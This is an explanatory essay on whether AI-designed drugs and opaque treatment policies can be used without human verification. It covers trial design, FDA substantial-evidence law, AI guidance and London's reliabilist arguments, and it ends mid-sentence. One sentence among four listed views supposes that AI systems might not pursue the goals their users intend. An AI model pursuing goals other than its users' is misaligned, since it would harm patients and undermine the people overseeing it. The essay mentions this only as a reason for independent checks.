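# Should AI-generated medical treatments be used without human verification? The role of clinical trials

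## What an AI-generated treatment is and how treatments are tested

An AI-generated treatment is a drug, treatment decision or procedure that an AI system largely chose or designed. Researchers test new treatments in clinical trials, which compare patients who receive the treatment with patients who do not. Trials measure a treatment's results, which can be good even when nobody knows why.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system designs a pill for a kidney disease that often ends in dialysis or death. Researchers randomly assign a thousand patients to take the pill and a thousand others to take an identical-looking placebo. After three years, 300 patients in the placebo group have died or gone onto dialysis, compared with 60 in the pill group, and most patients who took the pill show no trace of the disease. Chemists know exactly what the pill contains, but nobody can explain how it works or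 why the AI system proposed this molecule out of millions of possibilities. The dispute is over whether doctors should be allowed to prescribe such a pill.

Such a case may soon be real. ProMarket reports that 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach phase 3, the large human trials that usually come last before approval.

### Three gaps in what people know

"Nobody understands this pill" can mean that nobody knows why the AI system chose the design, how the pill produces its effect in the body (its mechanism of action), or whether it helps patients. In the kidney case, the trial has resolved only whether the pill helps patients.

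The gap about the AI system's choice comes from how engineers build such systems. The philosopher Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a neural network is in one sense completely transparent, because anyone with access can inspect every number in it, perhaps billions of them, and a computer can run the whole calculation. But people generally cannot translate those numbers into reasons about the network's subject, such as kidneys or earthquakes. A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them.

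Closing one gap in understanding may not close another. Chemists might discover that the kidney pill blocks a familiar enzyme, which would explain how it works but not why the AI system chose it. Or engineers might reconstruct the choice and find only that the molecule resembled others in the training data that had done well in some laboratory test. That would not explain how the pill affects the kidney.

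A persuasive mechanism does not prove that a treatment benefits patients. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi imagine an Alzheimer's drug whose mechanism looks convincing in a model, though nobody has shown that it alters the disease. They think only a real trial would be enough for such a drug. Doctors have also long used treatments whose benefit is clear but whose mechanism is not. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, mention general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and lithium, for which they still lack one.

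There is a mathematical reason why success in patients can leave the mechanism open. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, set it out for inferences in general. Let *o* stand for everything that researchers record about their patients and *z* for the hidden mechanism. The data can at best fix *p(o)*, the probability of each pattern of observations. Now take any rule *q(z | o)* that assigns probabilities to mechanisms given the observations. Multiplying the two gives a complete account of the world:

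*p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)*

Summing that account over all the mechanisms always gives the same *p(o)*, so every choice of *q* fits the data equally well. Suppose the kidney pill calms immune cells according to one theory and blocks scar tissue according to another, and both theories predict the same recoveries. A trial that recorded only recoveries would not show which theory is right, even if it were ten times as large. Kidney biopsies might, because they provide a different kind of observation.

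### Four kinds of AI-generated treatment

The most conventional kind of AI-generated treatment is a new use for an existing drug. For example, an AI system might search medical records or chemical data and propose that a cancer drug could help treat Alzheimer's disease. BrightFocus' *Phases of Clinical Trials* explains that doctors already know a good deal about such a drug's side effects, so it can sometimes go straight to the second phase of testing.

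A newly designed molecule has no such history. No human body has ever met it, so its safety is as uncertain as its benefit.

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment or dose based on a patient's condition. For example, a program in an intensive care unit might read blood pressure and laboratory results every hour and use them to set the dose of a drug, following a rule it learned from the records of earlier patients. The drug may be decades old, but the decision about who gets it, when, and at what dose is AI-generated.

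An AI-generated treatment can also be a procedure that an AI system plans or performs, for example by choosing the path of an incision. *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, an article on opaque systems in the operating room, argues that surgeons who take advice from such a system during an operation don't need to understand how it reached the advice, but do need to know that the tool works as promised. Colleagues can examine a plan that is ready the day before surgery, whereas advice that arrives during the operation is closer to a treatment policy, and the surgeon has only seconds to consider it.

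Among AI-generated treatments, a molecule and an opaque treatment policy differ most sharply. A molecule is a fixed object, so any laboratory can determine its structure, check its purity and test it in cells and rats, even if the AI system that generated it has been deleted. Every patient in a trial takes the same compound. An opaque policy makes a new decision for each patient, so there is no single dose to examine in a laboratory. A new patient may have a combination of age, illnesses and blood results that no earlier patient had, and the doctor sees a recommendation with no reason attached. Researchers can still run a trial in which the policy treats half the patients and doctors treat the rest in the usual way. The trial would fairly measure how well the policy works for the average patient, but would provide much less evidence about how well it works for a particular patient.

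Like a pill, a dosing policy can be fixed. Engineers can freeze it so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, although nobody can read the policy to see how it chooses that dose. A pill also acts differently in different patients, but everyone at least knows what the patient is getting.

Duede separates the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether it is right. In one of his examples, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometry. The network was roughly 78 per cent accurate, compared with about 25 per cent for chance, so some connection probably existed. Mathematicians framed a conjecture, found counterexamples, repaired it and proved the repaired version. The proof does not depend on the network. Much the same is true of a molecule that goes on to a proper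 trial, since the case for giving it to patients rests on the trial. But where the output is itself the decision, as in a medical diagnosis, Duede grants that opacity can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified. This seems to apply to a dose chosen by an opaque policy.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) disputes the clean split between discovery and justification. It argues that the two are often intertwined, because theory, track record and validation practice already shape researchers' judgment of which outputs to pursue. The objection seems weak for the kidney pill, since a sound trial would expose a bad guess whatever its source, though the volunteers would bear any harm. It is stronger if the same AI system also picks the dose, the patients and the outcome to measure, because the trial's design then depends on the system's judgments.

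Many policies begin as predictions, but an accurate prediction does not prove that acting on it will help. Mukundan and colleagues insist that this benefit is a separate claim, about the effects of a decision policy. They discuss a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It agreed closely with ophthalmologists' readings of existing images, but its users would still have to establish whether it can guide referral or treatment in a particular clinic.

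### One drug, from the laboratory to the final trial

After the AI system proposes the kidney pill, which we will call drug K, chemists make the compound and confirm that it matches the design. They add it to kidney cells, then give it to animals at rising doses and look for damage. These tests rule out compounds that can't be manufactured reliably or that poison animals at or near a useful dose, but they can't rule out failure in people. *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, warns that preclinical work is no substitute for studying how a drug interacts with the human body. Before the first volunteer takes a dose, the company sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing information and study plans, and reviewers have 30 days to respond.

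Testing in people then generally runs through three phases, for which the guide gives these round figures:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, the shares imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 come out of phase 3 successfully.

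In phase 1, forty healthy volunteers take drug K, starting with tiny doses. Researchers measure how the body absorbs the drug and gets rid of it, and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Development usually stops here if people cannot tolerate the drug or it never reaches the blood. *Phases of an investigation*, the US rule on trial phases in the eCFR, also includes studies of mechanism of action in phase 1, so researchers can try to find out how drug K works at this stage.

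Phase 2 enrolls people who have the disease. Three hundred patients receive one of three doses of drug K or a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same. In late phase 2, researchers look for the dose that best balances benefit and side effects, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*. Suppose the lowest dose does nothing, the highest makes patients sick and the middle one cuts the protein in their urine by half. That result would rule out two doses and make it unlikely that drug K is inert, but it would not establish that patients live longer or avoid dialysis.

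Phase 3 is the trial in the opening case. Each part of its design removes a rival explanation for the good result.

The control group, the thousand patients on placebo, accounts for the possibility that patients would have improved anyway. Kidney disease can improve and worsen on its own, and people tend to join trials when they feel worst. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes the control group's purpose as separating the treatment's effects from those of the disease's natural course, people's expectations or other treatment. Instead of a placebo, researchers can use no treatment, a different dose, an established drug, or patients from outside the trial as the comparison. The choice affects what they can conclude. If drug K merely matched an established drug, both might have worked or neither might have. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating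 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains this ambiguity.

Randomisation guards against the two groups differing from the start. If doctors chose who got drug K, they might favour younger patients, or those likely to keep their appointments. Assigning patients by chance avoids systematic differences, even in traits that nobody has thought to measure.

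Random assignment also makes it possible to calculate how likely a result is to arise by chance. Of the 2,000 patients, 360 died or went onto dialysis. If drug K did nothing, those same 360 people would have done so whichever pill they took, and random assignment would have put about 180 of them in each group. A split at least as uneven as 200 to 160 would occur by chance in about two trials in a hundred. The actual split, 300 to 60, would almost never occur by chance. This reasoning doesn't rely on any facts about enzymes, immune cells or the AI system, so a randomised controlled trial can answer the question about benefit while the other two stay open.

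Blinding reduces the bias that comes from knowing who received which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know. Without blinding, patients on drug K might report feeling better because they expect to, and staff might try harder to get them to attend follow-up visits or record their side effects more carefully. Analysts might also choose the statistical method that makes the drug look best.

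Finally, a trial needs an endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. A clinical endpoint reflects how patients feel, function or survive. The trial of drug K used one, death or dialysis within three years. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measurement, like the urine protein in phase 2. Surrogates are tempting because disability, organ failure and death take a long time to measure, as Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* notes. But a drug could clear protein from the urine without slowing kidney failure. Counting deaths and dialysis directly avoids this problem, though it doesn't rule out a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand or one that appears in year five.

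### What "human verification" can mean

Someone who asks for human verification of drug K may be asking for outcome evidence, which comes from people testing whether the drug changes what happens to patients. People have tested this for drug K.

Or the person may want people to understand the mechanism. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified when it has passed checks that the scientific community accepts, and understood when members of that community can also explain it, defend it and contest it. By these definitions, Drug K is verified but not understood. Heidari and Mohseni want the community to keep the skills to examine such findings without depending wholly on a particular AI system, though they don't require any one person to grasp everything.

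An audit of the AI examines the system rather than the treatment. In their Petrie-Flom Center essay, Epstein and Niazi ask that reviewers be able to see the training data, assumptions and failure modes of any model that supports an approval, and that developers test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Mukundan and colleagues propose that independent reviewers examine a "validity case", a file that states the exact claim an institution wants to rely on, the evidence and assumptions behind it, the uses it permits, and what happens if the support fails. Even if the network stays opaque, an audit might reveal, for instance, that hardly any of the training data came from women.

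The last meaning is approval by a responsible person. Heidari and Mohseni want a named human to answer for each research question and conclusion, to endorse it for reasons they can state, and to have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. A doctor who signs whatever the screen displays would not meet these requirements. The dispute is about whether the trial is a good enough reason for a doctor to approve drug K.

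There are four competing views on whether AI-generated treatments should be used without human verification. The first is that a sound clinical trial is enough, and doctors may use a treatment that has passed one even if nobody can explain how it works. The second is that people must also understand why the treatment works. The strict version requires this understanding before anyone uses the treatment, while the milder version, which Heidari and Mohseni defend, lets patients take it under the label "not yet understood" while researchers keep working to explain it as a priority. The third is that good predictions can replace some trials, so regulators should require a trial only where validated models, laboratory data or smaller studies cannot settle the remaining uncertainty. The fourth is that AI-designed treatments need extra checks that are independent of the AI, because nobody has yet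 confirmed that such systems are reliable on new kinds of problems or that they pursue the goals their users intend.

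## What regulators require before a treatment is used

In the United States, a company can sell a new drug only after the FDA approves it. The FDA decides mainly on evidence of what the drug does to patients, and it can approve a drug even if nobody can explain how the drug works. It has also begun to advise companies on AI, but only on AI that produces evidence about a drug, not AI that designs one.

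### Substantial evidence

Before 1962, the U.S. FDA could block a drug for being unsafe, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked. Congress required proof of effectiveness as well as safety in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The Supreme Court later explained (opinion on FindLaw) that the FDA must refuse a drug, or withdraw an approved one, if there is no "substantial evidence" that it is effective for its intended use.

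Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", conducted by qualified experts. The results must let qualified experts conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect its label claims. Drug K's label would claim that the pill reduces the risk of death or dialysis, and the trial of 2,000 patients would be the main evidence for that claim.

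The FDA's regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes reports of such studies the primary basis for judging whether there is substantial evidence that a drug is effective. Their stated purpose is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, which does not require knowing how the drug works.

### Whether anyone has to know the mechanism

US law does not make a known mechanism a condition of approval. Congress listed six grounds in 1962 on which the government must refuse a drug:

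- the company has not tested its safety adequately;
- the tests show that it is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe;
- the manufacturing process cannot preserve its identity, strength, quality and purity;
- there is too little information to judge its safety;
- there is no substantial evidence that it is effective;
- its label is false or misleading.

If none of these grounds applies, the government must approve the drug, so an unexplained mechanism alone does not justify a refusal. The FDA's later regulation on refusals, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), repeats the grounds on safety and effectiveness almost word for word.

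The labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.57 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), is more direct. Subsection 12.1 of a prescription drug's label must summarise what is known about how the drug works in humans, at levels from the receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the label must say so. This requirement implies that the FDA can approve drugs with unknown mechanisms. Drug K's label could state that its mechanism of action is unknown. The 2026 text in the eCFR still has the same heading.

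European law appears to take the same approach. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, summarises the law as requiring demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, with benefits that outweigh the risks. Article 26 of the EU's 2001 medicines directive has similar grounds for refusal: an unfavourable balance of benefit and risk, poorly substantiated efficacy, or a composition that differs from the one declared.

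Mechanistic evidence still has several uses in a review, such as supporting a clinical trial. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 allowed the FDA to accept a single adequate and well-controlled trial if other evidence confirms the result. Mechanistic evidence can be part of that confirmation, but it cannot replace the trial.

Knowing a drug's mechanism can also help reviewers judge safety. Suppose a drug damages the hearts of dogs at high doses. If chemists know that the damage occurs through an enzyme that humans lack, reviewers may worry less. If nobody knows the cause, reviewers may decide that they have too little information about safety and ask for more tests, which can delay the drug or prevent its approval.

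Finally, a drug's known mechanism can justify a warning without evidence from a trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a drug has a well-understood mechanism that could harm a developing baby, the label must explain the mechanism and the potential risk. The label must also cover predicted drug interactions and relevant harms seen with other drugs of the same class. Suppose drug K blocks an enzyme, and other drugs that block it are known to cause birth defects. Doctors would get a warning even if no pregnant woman had ever taken drug K. If the mechanism were unknown, they might have to rely on animal studies until human cases appeared.

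### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for use in regulatory decisions. For example, a company might use a model to predict how the body absorbs a drug, assess patients' outcomes in a trial, or reduce the number of animal studies. The FDA recommends seven steps for deciding whether to trust such a model.

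The company begins by stating the question that the model will help answer. In the FDA's example, drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation in a hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use an AI model, and its question is which participants are at low enough risk to go home instead.

In step 2, the company defines the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role and what other evidence people will consider. Drug A's model would use participants' characteristics and laboratory results to sort them into low-risk and high-risk groups, and this sorting alone would determine who goes home.

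Step 3 is to estimate the model risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be. For drug A both are high, because the model decides alone and a participant could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA compares this with an AI system that uses images to check whether vials of drug B contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, which are also serious. But the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch as well, which reduces the AI system's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

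In step 4, the company plans how to show that the model is credible, with stricter tests for riskier models. The plan should describe the model's inputs, structure and training, and explain why the training data are relevant and reliable. The company should then test the model on independent data, such as data from another trial or health system, and report the uncertainty in its performance. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well they perform together. Even an accurate model might lead doctors to make worse decisions, for example if they ignored it at the wrong times.

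The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results and any departures from the plan in step 6. In step 7, the company and the FDA consider whether the model is good enough for its intended use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, train it on more data, introduce safeguards, try another modelling approach, or abandon that use of the model.

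An opaque model could pass through all seven steps. The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks for "methodological transparency", which means that the company should describe in detail how it developed the model. The FDA does not ask the company to give an understandable reason for every output.

### Why the guidance leaves out drug discovery

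The FDA explicitly excludes AI used in drug discovery from the guidance, but does not give a reason. This is probably because the guidance is about evidence, and an AI system's choice of molecule is not evidence that the molecule is safe or effective. The FDA can ignore the choice and examine the tests that follow.

The guidance can apply to some uses of an AI system and not others. It does not apply when the system that designed drug K chooses the molecule. But if the same system predicts which dose will be safe for patients with failing livers, and the company uses that prediction in its application instead of running a study, the seven steps apply to the prediction.

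The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and no final version seems to have appeared by December. It does not bind companies or the FDA, and even a final version would only make recommendations. On a web page dated 16 November, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority. The page uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order directs federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", as the FDA (2026) explains elsewhere.

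### International principles and new leaders at the FDA

In January 2026, the EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence. The principles apply to laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but their stated scope does not mention drug discovery. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that the regulators want companies to match their precautions to the risk throughout a product's life and to follow current AI standards.

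The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* presents all ten principles as ones that developers "can consider". The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore seems to go too far in *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) when it says that two of them, on data governance and model design, make traceable and suitable data "mandatory".

The same month, regulators and industry adopted M15, an international guideline on the use of models in drug development. According to Crowell & Moring, the guideline covers AI models, and companies should disclose any limits on how well a model can be explained. A company can apparently still use a model it cannot fully explain, as long as it discloses this.

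European law may put more pressure on companies after a drug is on sale. Crowell & Moring reads the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as presuming that a product was defective if its manufacturer does not disclose, or cannot explain, how an AI system reached an output. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive. It is unclear how a court would apply this to drug K, since the patient takes a pill and never deals with the AI system that designed it. The rule concerns compensation for harm, so it would not stop regulators from approving the pill.

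Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that three people who had led the FDA's work on AI left in 2026: the commissioner, Marty Makary; the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh; and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. Makary had promoted Elsa, a language model that helps FDA staff write and summarise reports. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the 2025 draft guidance, said it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI efforts.

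The departures could delay the final guidance. New leaders cannot abolish the requirement for substantial evidence, because only Congress can change it, but they have some freedom to decide what evidence meets it.

### Changes to animal and trial evidence

The FDA is changing its regulations to better accommodate alternatives to animal tests. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces the term "animal" studies with "nonclinical" studies in many places. The National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that the new term covers animal studies, tests on cells, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices that use living cells to imitate part of an organ. The rule adds no testing requirements. It will take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections and withdraws it.

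In a draft guidance from March 2026, the FDA asks what decision an alternative to animal studies will support, whether it reflects the relevant human biology, whether its results are reliable and reproducible, and whether it performs well enough for its purpose. The FDA may accept a method's results as evidence even if the method has not been formally validated. It also acknowledges that animal studies may remain important when harm arises from interactions between several organs.

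These questions could be harder to answer for a drug whose mechanism is unknown. A trial in patients tests drug K in the whole human body, including whatever process it affects, while a kidney chip contains only the cells and conditions its makers included. If nobody knows how drug K works, it is hard to tell whether the chip includes that process. Knowing how a drug works may therefore become more important when models replace animals or patients.

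The FDA also has a new framework for the evidence it needs on rare diseases, where a company may not be able to find enough patients for a large trial, as Jensen (2026) reported in October in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. According to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026), Diamantas wants evidence suited to each situation to become the norm, and the FDA was taking public comments until 11 December. Separate draft guidance on personalised gene therapies would let companies add some patient-specific versions without new trials, according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*. Neither initiative is aimed at a drug like K, which a company can test in thousands of people.

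### Monitoring and withdrawal

A company still has legal duties after its drug is approved. Under the 1962 Act, it must keep records of patients' experience with the drug and report to the government as regulations require. Officials can inspect and copy the records. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the label to list harms identified from reports after approval, separately from those found in trials. The list includes a bad event only if there is some basis to believe that the drug caused it.

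A company may use AI to sort through these reports, but it remains responsible for meeting its duties. According to the FDA's draft guidance, companies generally keep the documentation for such systems themselves and provide it on request, for example during an inspection.

The government must withdraw a drug's approval, after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing, if experience or tests show that it is unsafe. It must also do so if new evidence means that the drug's safety is no longer established, or that there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, so officials do not have to prove that a drug is dangerous before removing it. An untrue statement of a material fact in the application is another ground for withdrawal. The government may also withdraw a drug if the company repeatedly or deliberately fails to keep the required records, or does not correct inadequate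 manufacturing or a misleading label within a reasonable time.

Because a hearing can take time, Congress allowed the health secretary to suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health, and to offer the company a faster hearing afterwards. Only the secretary, or whoever is acting in that role, can make this decision.

The FDA can withdraw a drug without knowing how it causes harm. If drug K began to cause liver failure in its fourth year on the market, the agency could withdraw it based on those cases, even if nobody could explain the harm or the drug's benefit.

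### What the FDA would check for drug K

If the company now applied for approval of drug K, the FDA would examine some parts of the drug's history closely and others hardly at all.

| Question | What the FDA checks |
|---|---|
| What is in the pill, and is every batch the same? | The manufacturing methods and controls must preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. |
| Is it safe enough? | The company must submit adequate safety tests, and the results must show that the drug is safe for its intended use. |
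| Does it work? | The company must provide substantial evidence. |
| How does it work? | The label must summarise the mechanism or state that the information is lacking. |
| Did AI produce any of the evidence? | The draft guidance recommends the seven steps. |
| Why did the AI system choose this molecule? | The guidance does not cover this, and it is not a condition of approval. |
| Is the AI system a reliable designer of drugs? | The guidance does not cover this either. |

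The FDA treats AI-generated molecules much as it treats those invented by people. A chemist who discovers a drug through a lucky guess, or for reasons that turn out to be wrong, can still win approval if the drug passes its tests. An opaque policy that sets a new dose for every patient raises different questions, partly under the rules for medical software.

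## The view that a sound clinical trial is enough

The FDA could approve drug K, the AI-designed kidney pill, even if nobody could explain how it works. Some philosophers and doctors think this is the right policy, and that a similar standard should apply to AI systems that help make medical decisions. They think a careful test of what happens to patients is the best reason to use a treatment, and that patients shouldn't have to wait for an explanation, though one would be welcome.

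The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known argument for this view in 2019. He was answering critics who wanted medicine to avoid opaque AI systems, even very accurate ones, because nobody could explain their outputs.

### London's argument

London borrows a distinction from Aristotle, who wrote about "empirics", people with long experience who get good results but can't say why. An empiric knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy, while a pure theorist knows that lean meat does but not which meats are lean. A complete expert knows both facts and can justify the advice. If a patient has to choose between the other two, Aristotle recommends the empiric, who knows what the patient should eat.

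London's first premise is that doctors don't have the complete expertise that structural engineers have, though many people expect them to. Engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, so they can explain why a bridge needs a certain thickness of steel and calculate how it will behave under load before anyone builds it. In medicine, the causes of many diseases and the mechanisms of many treatments are uncertain. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) quotes London's description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". This means that doctors often have no theory of why a treatment works, rely on an observed link between the treatment and recovery, and can't see what happens in between.

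London thinks this is true of doctors' own judgment too. Suppose a doctor must decide whether an 80-year-old with diabetes and a weak heart should take a drug that researchers tested on healthier people. She weighs dozens of clues and may not be able to reconstruct how she did it. Another doctor with the same facts might decide differently.

London's second premise is that the results of careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Most drugs fail in development, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they would work. Much of the evidence for such theories comes from studies of cells and animals, which are poor guides to what happens in people. A randomised controlled trial can establish that a drug causes an improvement even if the theory that inspired the drug is false. He adds that some treatments based on plausible theories harmed patients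 for years before trials revealed the harm.

The third premise is that demanding explanations can lead to more deaths. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 500 of them have cancer. An opaque program finds 95 per cent of the cancers, while a program that doctors can follow finds 90 per cent, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the second program will miss 25 more cancers. London concludes that a blanket preference for interpretable systems is unjustified in fields where causes are poorly understood. He doesn't object to engineers relying on explanations, and his argument would weaken in any part of medicine where people came to understand the causes as well as engineers understand bridges.

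The third premise also depends on opaque systems being more accurate. *Data over dialogue* (2025) points out that London's argument and much of the technical literature assume this trade-off between accuracy and transparency. According to Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models are necessarily better. But Grote notes that nearly all recent breakthroughs in medical AI have come from deep learning, which produces the most opaque models. If a model that doctors can follow performs just as well, London's argument gives them no reason to choose the opaque one.

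Patients who need drug K don't have that choice. No equally good pill has a known mechanism, so their alternative is ordinary care. Judging by the trial, if regulators withheld drug K for three years while people tried to find out how it works, about 240 more patients in every thousand would die or go onto dialysis.

### What London would require instead

London does not think doctors should simply trust AI. He wants developers to name the exact task that a system performs, much as a drug's label names the disease it treats, and to discourage other uses. They should test the system on several datasets and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should then keep checking it as their patients and practices change.

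An AI system could perform very well on old records and still fail these tests. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a 2020 study in which a machine learning system seemed to identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes, with an accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent. Other researchers later showed that many of the "microbial" sequences were probably human DNA mislabelled in genetic databases. Some of the microbes the system relied on had never been found in people. High accuracy on existing data was therefore not the kind of evidence London has in mind, and noticing the problem required some knowledge of biology.

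Some builders of medical AI want their own models to meet the standard that applies to medicines. *OASIS +* presents a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Its developers suggest a trial in which doctors see the model's predictions for some randomly chosen patients and not for others. They think hospitals should adopt the model if the patients whose doctors saw the predictions do better.

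In 2022, McCoy and colleagues made a similar argument from evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks medical evidence by how well it guards against bias. In the usual ranking, as Grote describes it, expert opinion is at the bottom, followed by studies that observe patients without assigning their treatment, with randomised trials at or near the top. Knowledge of a treatment's mechanism ranks low because it is only indirect evidence that the treatment works. McCoy and colleagues compare the demand for explainable AI to a demand for mechanisms. They think explanations are valuable only as a means to ends such as better performance or trust, so a medical AI system could be evidence-based without being explainable if good studies showed that it worked.

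Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge a rival school of thought about medical evidence, which rejects this ranking and wants reviewers to consider evidence of mechanisms alongside trials. McCoy and colleagues have shown that opaque AI can meet the standards of evidence-based medicine, but that will not persuade someone who thinks those standards neglect mechanisms.

### Aspirin, lithium and general anaesthesia

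Supporters of this view often cite treatments that doctors used long before anyone could explain how they worked. The three most common examples have quite different histories.

London says that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899. In 1971, the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Chemists later found that it does this by permanently disabling the enzyme that starts prostaglandin production. The gap between Bayer's first sales and Vane's finding was 72 years, or closer to a century if one includes related drugs that doctors were already using in the 1870s.

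Lithium's mechanism has been unknown for longer. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and psychiatrists still prescribe it for bipolar disorder. Lithium blocks several enzymes inside cells, including two that help relay signals, and researchers have based a theory of how the drug works on each of those two. After more than 75 years, nobody has established which of these effects, if any, steadies a patient's mood.

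The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, two scientists independently noticed that anaesthetics tend to be stronger the more easily they dissolve in oil, which suggested that they work by disturbing the fatty membranes around nerve cells. That theory lasted for decades. In 1984, researchers showed that anaesthetics can act directly on a protein with no fat present, and most scientists now believe that proteins on nerve cells are the main targets. Many anaesthetics strengthen a receptor that quiets nerve cells. But scientists still only partly understand how these changes make a person unconscious.

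Given these histories, it is hard to say what would count as an explanation if regulators required one. Scientists can name a protein that an anaesthetic acts on but can't explain why the patient loses consciousness, so regulators would probably have to ban general anaesthesia if they required an explanation of every step from a drug to its effect. If they required only the name of the protein, drug K might qualify after a few months of laboratory work.

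*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* adds paracetamol and MRI scanners to the list of things that clinicians use without fully understanding. The scanner is a poor comparison for drug K, which nobody can explain. Most doctors couldn't explain how a scanner makes an image, but physicists and engineers can, and a hospital can call them if something goes wrong.

The historical examples also support clinical trials less than they might seem to. Aspirin and ether came into use decades before the first modern randomised trial, which British researchers published in 1948. Surgeons could see that ether worked without a trial, because patients who would normally have screamed lay still. Lithium fits the argument better, since psychiatrists were testing it against placebos by the 1950s and the FDA approved it for mania in 1970. The three cases show that doctors have long accepted treatments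 they couldn't explain, but not that a single successful trial made those treatments acceptable.

### Trusting a reliable process

London focuses on whether a treatment or system produces good outcomes. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor can trust the process that produced a result. Their answer is computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor may believe a system's result without seeing how the system works if the system is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

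They first argue that transparency isn't enough on its own. Suppose an opaque network classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and a second program produces a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it. The doctor has to decide whether the heat map accurately describes what the network did. If the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem again. Grote reports a set of experiments that support this worry. Researchers compared the heat maps of trained networks with those of untrained ones, and some popular methods often produced much the same picture for both.

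Durán and Jongsma's own example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The medical staff can't follow its calculations, but they may trust a dose if the system is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- **Verification and validation:** developers check the system's answers against known solutions and experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they test whether its results reflect something real or are an artefact of how they built the model.
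- **Track record:** they look at how earlier systems and methods of this kind have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma would count transparency as further evidence, but not sufficient evidence. They also warn that reliability depends on where a system is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the New York hospital that helped train it and a hospital in Copenhagen.

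The formal version of their principle compares two probabilities:

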